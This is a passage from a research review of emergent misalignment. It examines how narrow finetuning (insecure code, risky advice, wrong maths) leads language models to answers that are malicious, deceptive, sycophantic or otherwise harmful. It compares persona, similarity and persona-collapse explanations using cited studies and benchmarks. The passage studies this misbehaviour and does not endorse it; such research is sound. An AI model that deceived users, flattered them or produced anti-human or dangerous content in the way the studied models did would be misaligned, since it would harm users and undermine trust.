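which requires every score to be either 0 or 100. The actual scores must therefore lie mostly towards the extremes, as one would expect from a character that appears in some answers and not in others. The pattern is not universal. On a version of a question from a user who has had enough of their husband, the average was 81.7 and the standard deviation 22.4, well below the possible maximum of 38.7, so that question probably drew more answers of intermediate harm. A judge that prefers extreme scores would also exaggerate the impression of an all-or-nothing character.

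The same model scored 79.8 on the plain version of the quick-buck question and 96.6 on a version in JSON, a structured data format. If one persona is responsible for the low-scoring answers, it appears much less often when the question is in JSON.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before narrow finetuning to partly predict which questions would later get harmful answers. They projected each question's activation a onto 150 random directions and used the squared projections, (a · dⱼ)², as inputs to a regression that discards unhelpful inputs. They fit the regression on some questions and used it to predict the average harmlessness score on others.

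| Training data | Test questions | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | General user questions | 39% to 44% |
| Risky financial advice | Questions about harmful topics | 46% to 52% |
| Insecure code | Questions about harmful topics | 22% to 38% |

The ranges cover activations from the pretrained and chat models, taken from the last token or averaged over the prompt. The regression did worse on all 200 reshufflings of the scores. For the general questions, the typical error was 26.5 points when guessing the overall average every time and 19.7 with the best regression. The predictions are far better than chance, but the errors on individual questions are still large.

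The regression could have learned either which questions resemble the training data or which ones give a bad character a chance to behave badly, so this result does not favour similarity over a persona. A better test is whether the same questions draw misaligned answers after training on different data. Zhang and colleagues compared 24 questions across their finetuned models. Some questions drew consistently safer answers in models finetuned from the same starting point, but the patterns also changed with the training data. The formula with a fixed character predicts the consistency but not the change. However, the researchers made this comparison by eye, on a small set of questions and with models from a single family.

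The effects of small wording changes are harder to explain with the similarity account. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of each of Betley's eight questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end, and sampled 30 answers to each variant. The average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points across a question's variants, depending on the model. If these figures are the gap between the highest and lowest variant, much of it could be sampling noise. If the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 35 points, 200 averages of 30 answers each would span about 35 points by chance.

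Some of the variation is real, because activations predict it, but distance from the training data does not. Its correlation with the evil score across variants of the same question was between −0.06 and −0.12 in the three models tested. Li and colleagues did better by fitting a direction v in the original model's activations to the finetuned model's evil scores on the 822 prompts. They then used

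(x − μ) · v

to predict the score of a new variant with activation x. This gave correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for the random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Fitting v requires scores from the finetuned model, so it is not a forecast made before finetuning. It does suggest that how badly a model answers depends on particular properties of the prompt and not just on its overall resemblance to the training data.

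### Comparison with models told to be evil

The persona h(q) in the formula can be measured separately by asking the original model to play an evil character. Li and colleagues did this with an evil system prompt and, in another test, with eight examples of evil answers to Betley's questions. They compared both with models finetuned on insecure code, using all 2,000 prompts because they had chosen the 822 with an evil prompt in the first place. The table gives the correlation between evil and distance from the insecure-code data:

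| Model | Finetuned | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. Their clearest evidence comes from Gemma. When prompted to be evil, the model gave its worst answers to questions unlike the code data, perhaps because coding requests leave less room for evil. After finetuning, it gave its worst answers to questions similar to that data. If finetuning had only produced the prompted character at the same strength on every question, the worst answers would still have been to questions unlike the data.

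Olmo's results suggest the opposite. With the evil system prompt, which had nothing to do with insecure code, Olmo showed the same relationship with distance as it did after finetuning. Its finetuned result therefore matches what a general evil persona would produce. The average correlation of −0.08 for prompted models hides this because it combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma.

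The two ways of prompting also gave different results in Olmo, −0.66 for the system prompt and 0.77 for the eight examples, even though both made the model evil through its prompt alone. This may be because the examples are conversational, so the prompts furthest from code may be most like them. If so, even a character set up in the prompt spreads partly by similarity, and a mismatch between a finetuned model and one kind of evil prompt is weak evidence about whether the finetuned model has a persona.

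The comparison has other limits. The finetuned models had an average evil score of 27.7, while those given the evil system prompt averaged 49.9, so the prompt may have produced a more extreme character than finetuning did. The comparison also covers only insecure code, the dataset whose misalignment directions agree least with those from the other datasets. Models trained on bad advice, which look most like a single persona internally, might match their prompted versions better.

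### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

A single misalignment rate can hide differences in how models misbehave, so Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false claims (hallucination) and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test prompts, about 400 for each behaviour, and the judges have separate instructions for scoring each one. When testing a model, the team left out prompts on the same subject as that model's training data.

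They finetuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, once per combination. For behaviour b, they measured the change as a share of the possible increase:

Δ_b = (r′_b − r_b) / (1 − r_b),

where r_b and r′_b are the rates before and after finetuning. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average change over all behaviours was 0.23 after training on bad data and −0.02 in the control models, most of which the team had trained on good answers to the same prompts.

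The usual misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions was a good guide to the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of finetuned models with matching rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the same model was retested on a different sample of prompts.

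These pairs differ in model as well as dataset, so they don't show that two datasets produce different personas in the same model. Averages over the eight models are more relevant. Insecure code and incorrect mathematics both left the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions at 0.00, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and incorrect mathematics raised deception by 0.31. If Betley's questions reliably detect the single bad persona, that persona could not have caused these increases.

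Differences in deception account for 63% of the largest disagreements between matched pairs, so they need some caution. The deception prompts pressure the model to deny a fact, and the original models already did so 40% to 70% of the time. This leaves so little room for an increase that even a small one produces a large score. For instance, Gemma 4 31B has a deception score of 0.43, but its rate of deception rose by only about 12 percentage points. A model may also give in to pressure without having a deceptive character.

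After subtracting each dataset's average profile from the EMERGE results, Domingues and colleagues found that one pattern, in which all eight behaviours rise together, accounts for 77.5% of the remaining variation between finetuned models. This seems to support a single persona, but the subtraction removed the differences that would show whether medical advice and insecure code produce different characters. What remains is mainly how strongly different models react to the same data. Subtracting each model's average instead would allow a fairer test with the same results. If one persona is responsible in each model, the profiles left after that subtraction should still differ mainly in strength.

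Profiles were more alike among the most misaligned models. Five finetunes with misalignment rates between 45% and 48% on Betley's questions had profiles that largely overlapped. Strong training may bring out a generally bad character whatever the data. Domingues and colleagues suggest that very misaligned models may also have less room to differ. They trained each combination only once, so some differences between profiles may be due to random variation between runs.

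### What happens to the other characters

All of these tests measure the model in its default role. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that finetuning might instead damage the model's ability to represent characters in general. They distinguish this "persona-model collapse" from the assistant shifting towards a darker character, but allow that both may happen at once.

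The study covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, each in its original form, after finetuning on secure code, and after finetuning on insecure code. Each version played 100 characters and, as each character, answered 30 questions about moral values ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The models gave more extreme answers after finetuning on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers in its original form, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code.

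After training on insecure code, the differences between the 100 characters' average answers grew by 70% on average. If finetuning had installed one character that took over every role, the characters should have become more alike. The role in the prompt clearly still affected the model's answers. The increase is not evidence of richer characters, though, because more extreme answers would increase this measure even if the characters had not become more distinct.

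The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the standard deviation between repeated answers. It fell by 75% on average after finetuning on insecure code, which corresponds to about four times as much variation. It fell by 60% after secure code, or about two and a half times as much variation, so much of the instability comes from finetuning on code of any kind. But when repeated answers differed, the insecure models' answers often differed by two points or more, while the secure models' answers usually differed by one.

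General damage does not seem to explain these results. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test after insecure-code training, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task that required the same kind of numerical answer.

The effect was much weaker for bad advice. In two Qwen models, training on bad medical, financial or sports advice increased the differences between characters by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their uncertainty. Consistency fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice. Costa and Vicente used gentler training settings for the advice, so either the data or the settings could explain the weaker effect.

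They also looked for collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B while it read instructions to play 1,000 characters. They counted the effective number of directions along which the activations varied using the participation ratio,

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1. The ratio was lower in the insecure-code model than in the original and secure-code models, most clearly in the final layers. This fits a model that represents characters more crudely, though it comes from one training run of each kind and does not show that the loss of detail causes misalignment.

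### Four descriptions of the change

The simplest description, one persona switched on to the same extent for every question, can't explain why Gemma's finetuned and prompted versions misbehave on different prompts, or why some datasets increase discrimination or deception without affecting the usual test questions. Letting the persona's strength depend on both the question and the training data removes the conflict, but the description then has a free parameter for every combination and could fit any result. Researchers could test this version by measuring the persona's strength independently, for example from the activity of OpenAI's toxic persona latent on each question. If there is one persona, equal activity on a question should lead to equally bad answers, whatever the training data.

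Another description is that finetuning weakens the assistant's role and leaves the model to drift into other characters. OpenAI's finding that assistant features become less active supports this, as does the inconsistency that Costa and Vicente measured. But a model can become much less consistent and still behave well. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's consistency in playing characters fell by 57% after training on secure code, while its average alignment score on Betley's questions was still 95.7 out of 100. On the assistant axis, angels lie about as far from the assistant as demons do, so something in the bad data must still determine which character replaces the assistant.

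Ordinary generalisation by similarity partly explains where the misbehaviour appears, but not why training on insecure code leads to malice in particular. For malice to result, the model must already link insecure code with other kinds of harm, and a representation of bad character is one way it could do so.

An explanation with several bad characters, or several traits that combine in different proportions, fits the results best. Training on obvious errors could then strengthen sarcasm, while training on insecure code could strengthen a desire for control, and each mixture could appear more often on prompts like its training data. The advice datasets may seem to produce one persona because they bring out similar mixtures. Like the persona selection model, this explanation can fit many outcomes, so researchers can test it only if they identify the traits in advance and use them to predict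 the profile that a new dataset will produce.
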